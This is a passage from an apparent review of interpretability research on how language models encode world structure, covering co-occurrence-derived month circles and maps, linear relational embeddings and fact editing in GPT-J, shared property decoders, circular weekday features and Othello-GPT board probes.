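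x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

In this idealized case, a probe has an R² of 0.61 using only the first wave, 0.76 using two, 0.83 using three and 0.94 using ten.

Karkada and colleagues proved a general version. With r components, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline but only as 1/√r for a map, so halving it takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. They tested the timeline rule on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted the probe to half of the years, and its error on those same years fell at about the predicted rate. The rule may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's compressed probes needed so many components to reach a high R².

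### How well real text fits

The derivation assumes that only distance matters, which is never exactly true but is nearly true for months. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) used a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words and replaced the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. These averages predicted the individual values with an R² of 0.87. In the resulting vectors, the typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, compared with 30 for a perfect circle.

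Years also fit well, except at the two world wars. The curve that Karkada and colleagues computed from Wikipedia has kinks there because so many articles discuss those years.

Their evidence for places is weaker. They assumed that the association between US states decays exponentially with distance, and they chose the decay rate by eye. The predicted patterns resembled those in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. However, the comparison left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mostly separated one-token names from two-token names, such as West Virginia. Because all the states belong to one country, the comparison also cannot show whether co-occurrence falls smoothly or drops suddenly across a national border. A sudden drop would produce something closer to country labels than to a map.

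More direct evidence on places came much earlier, in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), which tested whether cities near each other appear in similar contexts. Louwerse and Zwaan used *latent semantic analysis*, an early method for compressing word counts into vectors, to measure the similarity of every pair of 50 large US cities. They did this with samples from three newspapers, each three to five million words long. They then arranged the cities on a plane to match these similarities as closely as possible, without using the true coordinates. One axis correlated with longitude, at 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44.

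Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could explain the result. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with a collection of a trillion words, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. These are weak compared with the results of 28 students in Memphis, whose average placements correlated with the cities' actual locations at above 0.8. *Grounding the ungrounded* (2014) reports that better ways of measuring co-occurrence improve such estimates.

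The method also cannot distinguish a map from its mirror image, because swapping north and south leaves the distances between points unchanged. A probe avoids this problem only because researchers fit it to true coordinates. Those labels determine which direction is north, while the arrangement of the points comes from the text.

### Removing the months from the table

If the circle of months came only from passages that mention two months together, erasing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues set the value for every pair of months to 0, the chance level, in the table for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. They changed only these entries, although they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting those sentences would also have changed how often each month appears near other words.

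They then computed vectors with 1,000 entries. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between them came close to the values the researchers had erased. (They left May out of the analysis, since "may" is also a common verb.)

The compression fills in the missing values using the other words in the table. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". Vectors with 25,000 entries could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros. Vectors with 1,000 entries keep only the strongest patterns, which include the yearly cycle because it appears in the rows of so many words.

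To explain this, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a *latent variable*, a quantity that influences the text without appearing in the table. Each word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most frequent, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is a bump centred on zero that averages out over the year. If nothing but the season connects the words, averaging over the year gives

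P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two seasons. For example, suppose the year has two halves, and "ski" and "snow" are each 1.5 times as frequent as usual in winter and 0.5 times in summer. They meet (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times as often as chance. "Beach" has the opposite pattern, so "ski" and "beach" meet only 0.75 times as often. The rule that co-occurrence depends on distance is no longer an assumption here but a consequence of the shared season. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months account for only 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary erasing those entries hardly matters.

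A smaller test supports the explanation. With the month pairs still at zero, ten seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by their relation to the month vectors, so the test shows only that a few well-chosen words are enough.

Maps may not be equally robust. Karkada and colleagues think that the argument also applies to geography, and some words could certainly serve the same role as "ski". Barenholtz found that the static vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and those of southern places to "dengue". But *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, which controlled word co-occurrence experimentally, found that traditional word-vector models could rebuild a map only if the city names themselves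 co-occurred. A model that stores individual instances could do so even when they did not. Whether indirect links suffice may therefore depend on the method and on how many other words carry the information.

### Whether a statistical origin deflates the evidence

These results can be read as showing that the map is a by-product of how people write. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interpreted Gurnee and Tegmark's results this way in *muddles about models*. He pointed to the 2009 study and argued that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. In his view, a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is no substitute for a map.

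Marcus also relayed a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published map puts some North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis bet that if the model were asked how far such a city is from a correctly placed one, its answer would not reflect the error, and he took this as evidence that the model does not use the map. The test is not quite fair, because the error may come from the probe rather than the model's own layout. But Davis is right to ask whether anything in the model depends on the map, and knowing where the map came from does not settle this.

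The opposite reading is that learning about the world from text means recovering the variable behind the statistics. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) formalizes this idea. It models an idealized world in which hidden events produce both images and text, and systems learn to tell which observations occur together. The inner products of the learned vectors then converge on the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the events, whether a system learns from images or text. As an illustration, the paper derives one layout of colours from co-occurrences in images and another from language, and the two roughly agree with each other and with human perception.

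Critics object that this account of world models is too permissive. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the account requires only vectors whose inner products reproduce the PMI of events, a standard Word2Vec would come close to meeting. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that agreement between models is not enough, since they may share accidental correlations. It asks for a criterion that determines what a representation is about, and suggests looking at the tasks the representation serves.

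The month experiment counts against the simplest version of the first reading, in which the vectors merely copy how often months appear together. The vectors correctly restore that information after someone has erased it. A historian who puts undated letters in order by the people they mention has learned something about the past, even though the only evidence was which names occur together. People may learn some geography this way too. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that even geographical maps, a typical product of spatial thinking, do not strictly require spatial computation.

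However, the errors reflect how people write. The timeline is distorted around the world wars because people write so much about them, and the month of May is misplaced because the word has a second meaning. The recovered variable therefore mixes when things happened with how people write about them. A standard matrix calculation recovers it in one step, without any reasoning.

The map's statistical origin makes it weak evidence of integrated knowledge, though it does not make the map false or empty. According to the theory, almost any system that compresses co-occurrence statistics will contain such a map, whether or not it can combine what it has stored.

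A geometry that arises from pairwise facts can still be useful for combining them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorize an artificial graph in which many long paths branch out from one root. The networks saw every link separately, along with the complete paths to some of the endpoints, and then had to produce the paths to the other endpoints. With a plain lookup table, finding the first step would require following the whole chain of links, which is very hard to learn without intermediate hints. The networks succeeded even on very large graphs. Their vectors reflected how many links apart two points were, even for points that never appeared together in training, so finding the first step became something like choosing a direction.

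Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why the networks learn this geometry rather than a lookup table that fits the data equally well. In a much simpler model, they traced the geometry to training's tendency to favour the leading eigenvectors. Their evidence comes from symbolic tasks, and they note that results on similar reasoning in natural language have been mixed.

### What the theory leaves open about language models

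The proofs cover only static word vectors. Karkada and colleagues observed matching circles and curves in Gemma 2 2B, but the theorems do not imply them. The theory also cannot explain a distortion they report. When Gemma is given only the word "May", the month is misplaced relative to the circle through all the layers. The distortion fades from layer to layer if "The month of the year is" comes before "May".

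In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) recorded the average attention between 1,000 common tokens and used it to predict how each token's average activation changes from layer to layer. The predictions got worse when they replaced measured attention with co-occurrence counts, though the counts came closer than the other substitutes. Early in training, three Pythia models predicted text equally well when averages replaced their actual attention. This stopped being true around the time the models began to pick up patterns from the current text. Word statistics may therefore describe models early in training better than fully trained ones.

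Probes also can't always read information from periodic patterns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found these patterns in the number representations of every model it examined, but probes could recover a number's remainder after division, such as whether it is odd or even, in only some of them. Restricting the training data, for instance by shortening the context, made the probes perform worse but left the periodic patterns in place.

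It is also unclear which statistics a language model draws on. Storan and colleagues examined the activations of Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations. The similarity of two activations depended on the angle between the objects in the sky, but the average similarity for each range of angles predicted individual similarities with an R² of only 0.49. To find the source of this structure, they searched 24 astronomy books and selected the four in which co-occurrence tracked position. Vectors from these books reproduced the layout of the sky roughly. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large reproduced almost none of it, because the names mostly have other meanings there. Those other meanings would also hide the signal in a single table of counts over all text, so a model that has learned the layout must somehow separate the astronomical uses of these names from the rest.

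The theory also does not cover most of what a model stores. It applies to families of words whose co-occurrence follows a symmetry, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families have none. Facts such as which company owns Beats Music do not lie along a scale of distance the way months, years and places do.

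## Attributes stored in the same way for many entities

Most facts don't involve a value on a scale, such as latitude, that a probe could read. For example, Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens plays the guitar. A model could still store such facts in a common form if one simple operation mapped any musician's activation to the right instrument.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for operations of this kind, mainly in GPT-J. It studied *relations*, which are types of fact, such as "plays the instrument", that link many subjects (Miles Davis) to their objects (trumpet).

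### From a musician to an instrument

When GPT-J reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early and middle layers gather information about Davis in the activation of the name's last token. Call that activation s. Call o the final-layer activation of the last token in the prompt, from which the model computes its next word. Everything in between is some function F, so that o = F(s). F runs through many layers and is not linear. A *linear relational embedding* (LRE) replaces it with a linear map W plus a constant b:

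LRE(s) = Ws + b

Hernandez and colleagues derived W and b from the model's own computation instead of fitting them to a list of right answers. For each of eight musicians, they computed the *Jacobian* J of F at the musician's activation s₀. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s, and it is the many-dimensional version of a curve's slope. The straight-line approximation to F around s₀ has slope J and constant F(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged the eight slopes to get W and the eight constants to get b.

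Suppose that activations were single numbers, and that two musicians have the values 1 and 3. F maps these to 5 and 9, and its slopes there are 1.5 and 2.5. The tangent lines at these points are 1.5s + 3.5 and 2.5s + 1.5, and their average is 2s + 2.5. For a third musician with the value 2, this average gives 6.5. If the model's real output is 6.75, the LRE is off by 0.25, which matters only if the error changes which word ranks highest.

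In GPT-J the averaged slope turned out to be too shallow. In the four relations where Hernandez and colleagues measured it, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as W predicted. They suspect the steps at which a model rescales its activations. Their remedy was to multiply W by a factor β, which they set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

They then measured *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model had the same top prediction for the first token of the answer. They tested only facts that the model recalled correctly. Scaling by β raised average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59.

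Two simpler methods were less faithful than the LRE. One was a linear regression trained on the same eight examples, and the other was adding a fixed vector to s, the method behind the old word-vector analogies such as "Paris − France + Spain = Madrid". An LRE also did badly when applied to the subject before the early layers had added information to it, so the name alone does not contain the answer in a form that an LRE can extract.

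How well the LRE works also depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then its faithfulness collapsed. There was no collapse when the prompts left out the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came straight after the name. Hernandez and colleagues infer that later layers erase information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word.

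### Which relations have a linear form

They tested 47 relations, which covered facts, common sense, word forms and stereotypes. Faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half of them. The rest varied widely, as these examples show:

| Relation | Different answers in the list | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
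| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Linear methods fail most clearly on company CEOs. GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly, yet no linear method reached more than 6% faithfulness at any layer the researchers used. The model evidently retrieves these facts in some other way. Hernandez and colleagues note that the worst relations have people or companies as answers, and suggest that there are too many possible answers for a model to encode linearly at a single layer.

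*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found the same spread. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. Some relations with middling scores in GPT-J did much better, such as landmarks and their countries at 80%, but CEOs stayed at 5%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored, and the figure for capitals rests on fewer than ten countries. The gap between capitals and fathers is far too large for these limitations to explain.

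The Jacobian method can miss information that is stored linearly, so a low score does not prove that such information is absent. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared LREs with a trained linear probe on properties of whole sentences, such as tense and truth. The probe matched two models' answers about tense with an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. LREs performed nearly as well as the probe only on truth, and their results depended heavily on the choice of β.

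In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover facts about entities, using many more examples than the eight used to fit an LRE. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, the probes recovered attributes of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages much better than guessing. On a separate benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the correct first token highest for 53 to 55% of facts, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Linear storage is therefore probably more common than LRE scores suggest. Whether it extends to a person's parents remains open, because the final list of relations for people did not include them.

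### First tokens and short lists

High faithfulness scores need as much caution as low ones, because faithfulness counts only the first token, which an LRE can match without identifying the answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B's answer to where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE that produces "University" for everyone would match all 54 without identifying any of the universities.

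The birth and election years of presidents were a more extreme case, with faithfulness initially at a perfect 1.000. The tokenizer had made the space before each year a separate token, so the LRE matched the model only in predicting that space. With the space included in the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

The task is also easy because there are few possible answers. The athletes in the original dataset play only five sports, and the landmarks are on only five continents, so an LRE can often be right by favouring the most common answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset but left out the landmarks' continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

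These artefacts do not explain the best results. Every country in the list has a different capital, and nearly every adjective has its own comparative, so favouring one answer would gain almost nothing in those cases. But the artefacts do make a score of 0.6 for universities much weaker evidence than a score of 0.9 for capitals.

### Changing the trumpet into a guitar

Faithfulness shows only that a linear map can imitate the model. To find out whether the model relies on what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. In the example with single numbers, where the LRE is 2s + 2.5, raising the output by 2 requires raising the activation by 2/2 = 1. With full activations, the required change is

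Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

where o is the model's final activation for Miles Davis and o′ is the one for Cat Stevens. They added Δs to Davis's activation and let the model carry on. The edit counted as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction.

The exact inverse of W does not work, because it magnifies the directions in which W is weak and noisy. The researchers kept only the strongest directions, 198 of 4,096 for instruments, and chose this number separately for each relation.

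After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Edits succeeded in 81% of cases on average, and in 99% for capitals. For the relations and layers the researchers plotted, the edits worked about as often as replacing Davis's whole activation with that of Cat Stevens, which sets a natural upper limit. Pasting the final activation for "guitar" into the same place worked less well, so the edit does more than insert the answer into the model's processing.

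For nearly every relation, edits succeeded more often than predictions were faithful. For CEOs, 31% of edits succeeded and 6% of predictions were faithful. Editing is easier because the edit only has to push the activation far enough in roughly the right direction for the rest of the model to produce the intended answer.

For many relations, the linear form influences the output. But the test covers only one answer at a time, so it does not check whether a model that now gives the guitar as Davis's instrument would also change its answers to other questions that depend on his instrument. Related text may also change. In one continuation, after an edit that replaced Apple with Google as the creator of Siri, GPT-J mentioned the assistant's success within Google Maps.

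Hernandez and colleagues also used LREs to look for knowledge that a model stores but does not output. They gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the fact. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time. An LRE applied to the activation at the last mention of "England" ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The misleading text changed the model's output but often left the stored attribute in place.

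### One decoder for several relations

If each relation had its own map, the relations would share a method of storage but no content. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, checked for shared content by applying each relation's decoder (its map and constant) to the subjects of every other relation. They began with the 47 relations, then built a set of 79 that overlap more in meaning. Their measure of faithfulness compares the decoder's output with the true object rather than with the model's own prediction.

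Decoders for related topics were often interchangeable. Three relations link an occupation, a university degree or a character trait to a typical gender. Each of their decoders scored about 0.65 on all three lists, and the decoder for occupations did better on character traits than the decoder for traits did. Relations whose answers are countries formed another such group. For example, the decoder for landmarks also worked on languages. Decoders scored zero when applied to an unrelated group. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

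Christ and colleagues conclude that these decoders are *property extractors*. On this account, the decoder for "landmark in country" extracts a coarse property, "country of X", rather than the relation of being located somewhere. A dish, a city or a surname can also have this property.

The gender result is weaker evidence for this than the country result, because there are only two possible answers for gender and many for country. A decoder that always produced the more common gender would score at least 0.5, so little of the 0.65 score can come from anything the three decoders might share.

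Some groupings had nothing to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "fastest" begins much as "fast" does. Another group paired chips with their manufacturers and theorems with the mathematicians they are named after. The chip's or theorem's name often includes the answer, so the decoder only has to copy it. Some groupings also differed from the categories the researchers expected. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles and one for people's names, and the relations the researchers had grouped under "age" had nothing in common.

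If relations share properties, their maps should take less space when stored together. Each map in GPT-J has more than 16 million entries, so the maps for all 47 relations have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues trained a compact network that turns a short description of a relation into the corresponding map. With fewer than a million parameters, it scored higher than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41. The comparison favors the network, because it learned from the full lists while each Jacobian map used only eight examples. For 34 of the 47 relations, the network did at least as well on subjects it had not seen as always guessing the most common answer.

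The compact network could also produce maps for relations absent from its training, but outside arithmetic it succeeded only when it had already learned a relation so similar that the two decoders were interchangeable. For arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", the maps it produced for held-out relations were right 96% of the time on average. Unlike "capital of" and "mother of", these relations form a series, with adding 6 between adding 5 and adding 7, so the network could interpolate between the ones it had learned.

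### What a subject's activation already offers

The coarse-property account suggests that a decoder's success depends mostly on what the model has stored in the subject's activation, regardless of which question follows. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with a readout they call the *entity lens*.

The researchers gave OLMo-3-7B a neutral prompt, "Russia is known for", and computed Jacobians as for an LRE, averaging them over eight other countries. Multiplying these by the difference between Russia's activation and those of the other countries gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The top words are those the model is most ready to produce about Russia in particular. The lens doesn't use a question about capitals or a list of them. For each relation, the researchers then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's eventual answer.

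The capital typically ranked around seventh, and a person's father around five-thousandth. Across 28 relations, the lens ranking correlated with the ranking by LRE faithfulness at ρ = 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out one type of subject at a time, and rose slightly when they controlled for how many subjects share each answer. LRE faithfulness was higher than the lens ranking predicted for relations with very few possible answers, and lower for parents and CEOs.

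Faithfulness therefore seems to depend largely on how prominent the answer is among the things the model associates with a subject. As a separate check, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11% of the time, and answers it mentioned often also tended to rank high in the lens.

In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's activation into vocabulary without any Jacobian predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 against 0.66). The lens result for that model was only 0.34 until the researchers added a line break to the start of the prompt. The lens is also a poor predictor of which individual facts within a relation an LRE will get right (median correlation 0.24). Some of its errors come from names.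 For the actor Barry Sobel, it ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" highly, apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel, who shares his surname.

An LRE adds a constant, which is the same for every subject, to a term that depends on the subject. In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the subject terms between the LREs for "capital" and "largest city", using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. The original LRE for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. It still gave 12 correct capitals with the subject term from "largest city", but none with the constant alone. With the subject term from "capital", the LRE for largest cities gave 8 correct answers, down from 12.

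So the constant mostly determines which relation the answer belongs to, while the subject term supplies information about the country that both relations can use. A subject term from the neutral prompt could partly replace the original, giving 7 capitals and 4 largest cities. Consistent with this, the LREs wrongly named Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. Texts associate these cities with those countries, but they are neither the capital nor the largest city.

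Ravfogel and colleagues propose a theory that fits this division of labour, in which a subject's vector is the sum of its attribute vectors, one for each relation, and a small MLP selects the attribute that answers the question. They proved that this scheme is compact, since the length of the vectors needs to grow only in proportion to R log N for N subjects and R relations.

They then trained one-layer models on 4,096 made-up subjects with up to 16 relations each, and the models learned much the same scheme. A linear map for each relation recovered the attributes almost perfectly. They also froze the trained model and wrote new subject vectors that encoded different facts. The frozen model answered many questions about these facts without further training, so its MLP had learned to select attributes from a subject's vector and had not merely memorized pairs. When the vectors were too short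 to hold all the facts, the models gave another attribute of the right subject in about 80% of their errors.

The facts in these experiments were random, so one subject's attributes had no connection to another's and there was no underlying world to reconstruct. The models still learned a linear format shared by thousands of subjects. A common format can therefore arise simply because it saves space, and it is not by itself evidence that the stored facts are integrated.

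### Facts that texts mention often

Even within one model, only some relations take the linear form, and training data explains part of the difference. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of text in the public training data of two OLMo models. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with the success of LRE edits. Counts of the subject or the object alone predicted that success less well.

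Edits almost always worked once the number of shared appearances passed a threshold, which was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. For GPT-J, the threshold was about 2,000, counted over the full dataset. This held regardless of how far training had progressed, so a relation that passed the threshold early already had a good LRE at that point.

Linear form and accuracy usually went together, but not always. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations appeared together only 21 times on average. The names may be part of the reason, since Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B associates the star name "rho01 Cnc" with machine tools. For dishes and their countries, edits worked 65% of the time at one stage of training, when the model's accuracy was only 42%.

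The link to frequency looks weaker in other measurements. For OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with the number of documents in which subject and object appear together, and at 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because they used a different model and score and a looser way of counting. Both results are correlations across a few dozen relations, and the frequent relations also differ from the rare ones in other ways. Countries and capitals, for example, are famous but also few in number.

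If frequency drives the effect, a model would use the shared format mainly for facts that many texts repeat. It would store less common facts in some other way, even when they are about the same subject.

### Properties and relations

Representing a property in the same way for many kinds of entity is a form of integration. Suppose a model uses the same "Italy" direction for pizza, the Colosseum and the surname Rossi. Later layers can then use that direction in the same way for all three. A store of independent associations would not require a shared direction. But word statistics could also produce one, as they produce maps, because texts about all three contain many of the same words.

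Such a mark does not record how a thing is connected with Italy. Albert Einstein was born in Germany, became a Swiss citizen and died in the United States. A model could not determine from three country marks on his activation which country goes with which event. To answer correctly, it needs separate marks for birth, citizenship and death, or some way of choosing among the countries that depends on the question.

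The experiment with capitals and largest cities shows that LREs can capture some of this. Both answers are cities in the same country, and changing only the constant often switched the answer from one to the other. "Property extractor" is therefore a little too strong for every decoder. But the constant, which is specific to the question, determined which city was chosen, and the switch worked for only about half of the countries.

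Rohweder and colleagues point out that parents would make a much better test. A person's mother and father are answers of the same kind, and the dataset lists both for 748 people. But the LREs for these relations almost never find the right name, so the researchers could not run the experiment. Family ties are a typical case of knowledge about how individuals relate to one another, and the linear account explains them least well. GPT-J gives the right mother for about 180 of the 994 people in the list, by some process that an LRE does not capture. Even a perfect LRE would lead only from child to mother, and models that can name a person's mother often cannot name the child when given the mother.

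## Relations among items: circles, hierarchies and game boards

Some structures inside language models have a *relational organization*, in which the distances and directions among activations match relations among the things they stand for. An "Italy" direction shared by pizza, the Colosseum and the surname Rossi is not enough for this, because it groups the three without arranging them.

A probe can read every label perfectly even when the arrangement of the representations doesn't reflect how the items are related. Suppose a model had a separate on-off switch for each day of the week, so that Monday was (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday was (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. A probe could identify every day, but each day would be 1.41 from every other, so the distances would not reflect the order of the week. If the days were instead evenly spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, Monday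 would be 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. The arrangement would then reflect the order of the week, and a model could use it to work out answers it had not stored individually.

### Calculating with weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such arrangements without specifying a shape in advance. They grouped features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, putting together those that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

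They also tested whether each pattern could be split into something simpler. Latitude and longitude, for instance, could be two separate quantities plotted together, and dog breeds could be a set of alternatives that are never active at once. A circle cannot be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other. All three circles ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on this test.

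Word statistics alone can produce a circular arrangement of the months, so finding one in a language model is not very surprising. Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use such circles to calculate. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of starting day and duration, and similar prompts for months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
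|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Always giving the same answer | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than someone who always answers "Monday" or "January". The larger models can do the task, so the researchers intervened on them in three steps:

1. They compressed the activations at the starting day to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with day number α at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).
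2. To change Monday into Friday, they calculated Friday's point from this formula and wrote it into the activation. They did not copy anything from a prompt about Friday.
3. They set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts, so that it carried no other information about the day.

In the early layers, this moved the models' predictions towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended on the angle. Times between days also fell in sensible places, such as "very late on Monday", which lay towards Tuesday.

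This is strong evidence that the models can take the starting day from the circle, but weaker evidence about how they then work out the answer. They could add two days by turning 2 × 360/7, or about 103 degrees, around the circle, which would take Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. But a model that looked up the answer for each combination of angle and duration would respond to the edits in the same way. The skill is also narrow, since both larger models failed when given the same kind of problem as bare arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

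### Trees of categories

Items can also form a hierarchy, in which a poodle is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. The distances between their representations can match a tree as well as a circle, and it takes surprisingly little to produce a match.

Suppose that every category has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and that a model represents each item by adding up the directions for everything above it:

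poodle = animal + mammal + dog + poodle direction

beagle = animal + mammal + dog + beagle direction

salmon = animal + fish + salmon direction

The squared distance between two items is then the number of directions they do not share. It is 2 for the poodle and the beagle, and 5 for the poodle and the salmon. Each number is also the count of steps between the two items in the tree (from poodle up to dog, mammal and animal, then down to fish and salmon). The squared distances match the tree exactly, although the model has stored only a set of labels for each item.

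Tree-shaped geometry is therefore less informative than it looks. It shows that items share labels at several levels, which organizes them, but it does not show that the model has anything further that connects the levels. Maps raised the same problem, because nested regional labels could be mistaken for coordinates. For hierarchies too, it matters more whether the structure affects the output, which varies between models.

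### A board recovered from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square, because a disc that Black placed may since have turned white.

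In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that players can fill. The training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, and the model received neither the rules nor any picture of a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games could not explain this, because the error rate on the test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, which removed about a quarter of the game tree.

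They then fitted probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, hardly better than on an untrained network. Using small neural networks as probes cut the error to 1.7%. But probes that flexible may have computed the board state themselves, without the model having done so, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

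*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) resolved this by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The model has to predict moves for both sides in turn, so whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" matters more than its colour.

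Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white matters so much because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t is +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A model can therefore represent ownership and turn linearly without a linear probe being able to read the discs' colours.

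Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well one could predict the board from who placed each disc, ignoring later changes of colour. This method is right about 80% of the time, while the linear probe for black and white does worse, at 74%. When discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the method reaches 81% and the linear probe 99%. Most of that difference must come from changes of colour that the model has tracked.

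#### Moves that follow an edited board

Both teams also intervened. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe gave a different owner for one square. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling familiar positions.

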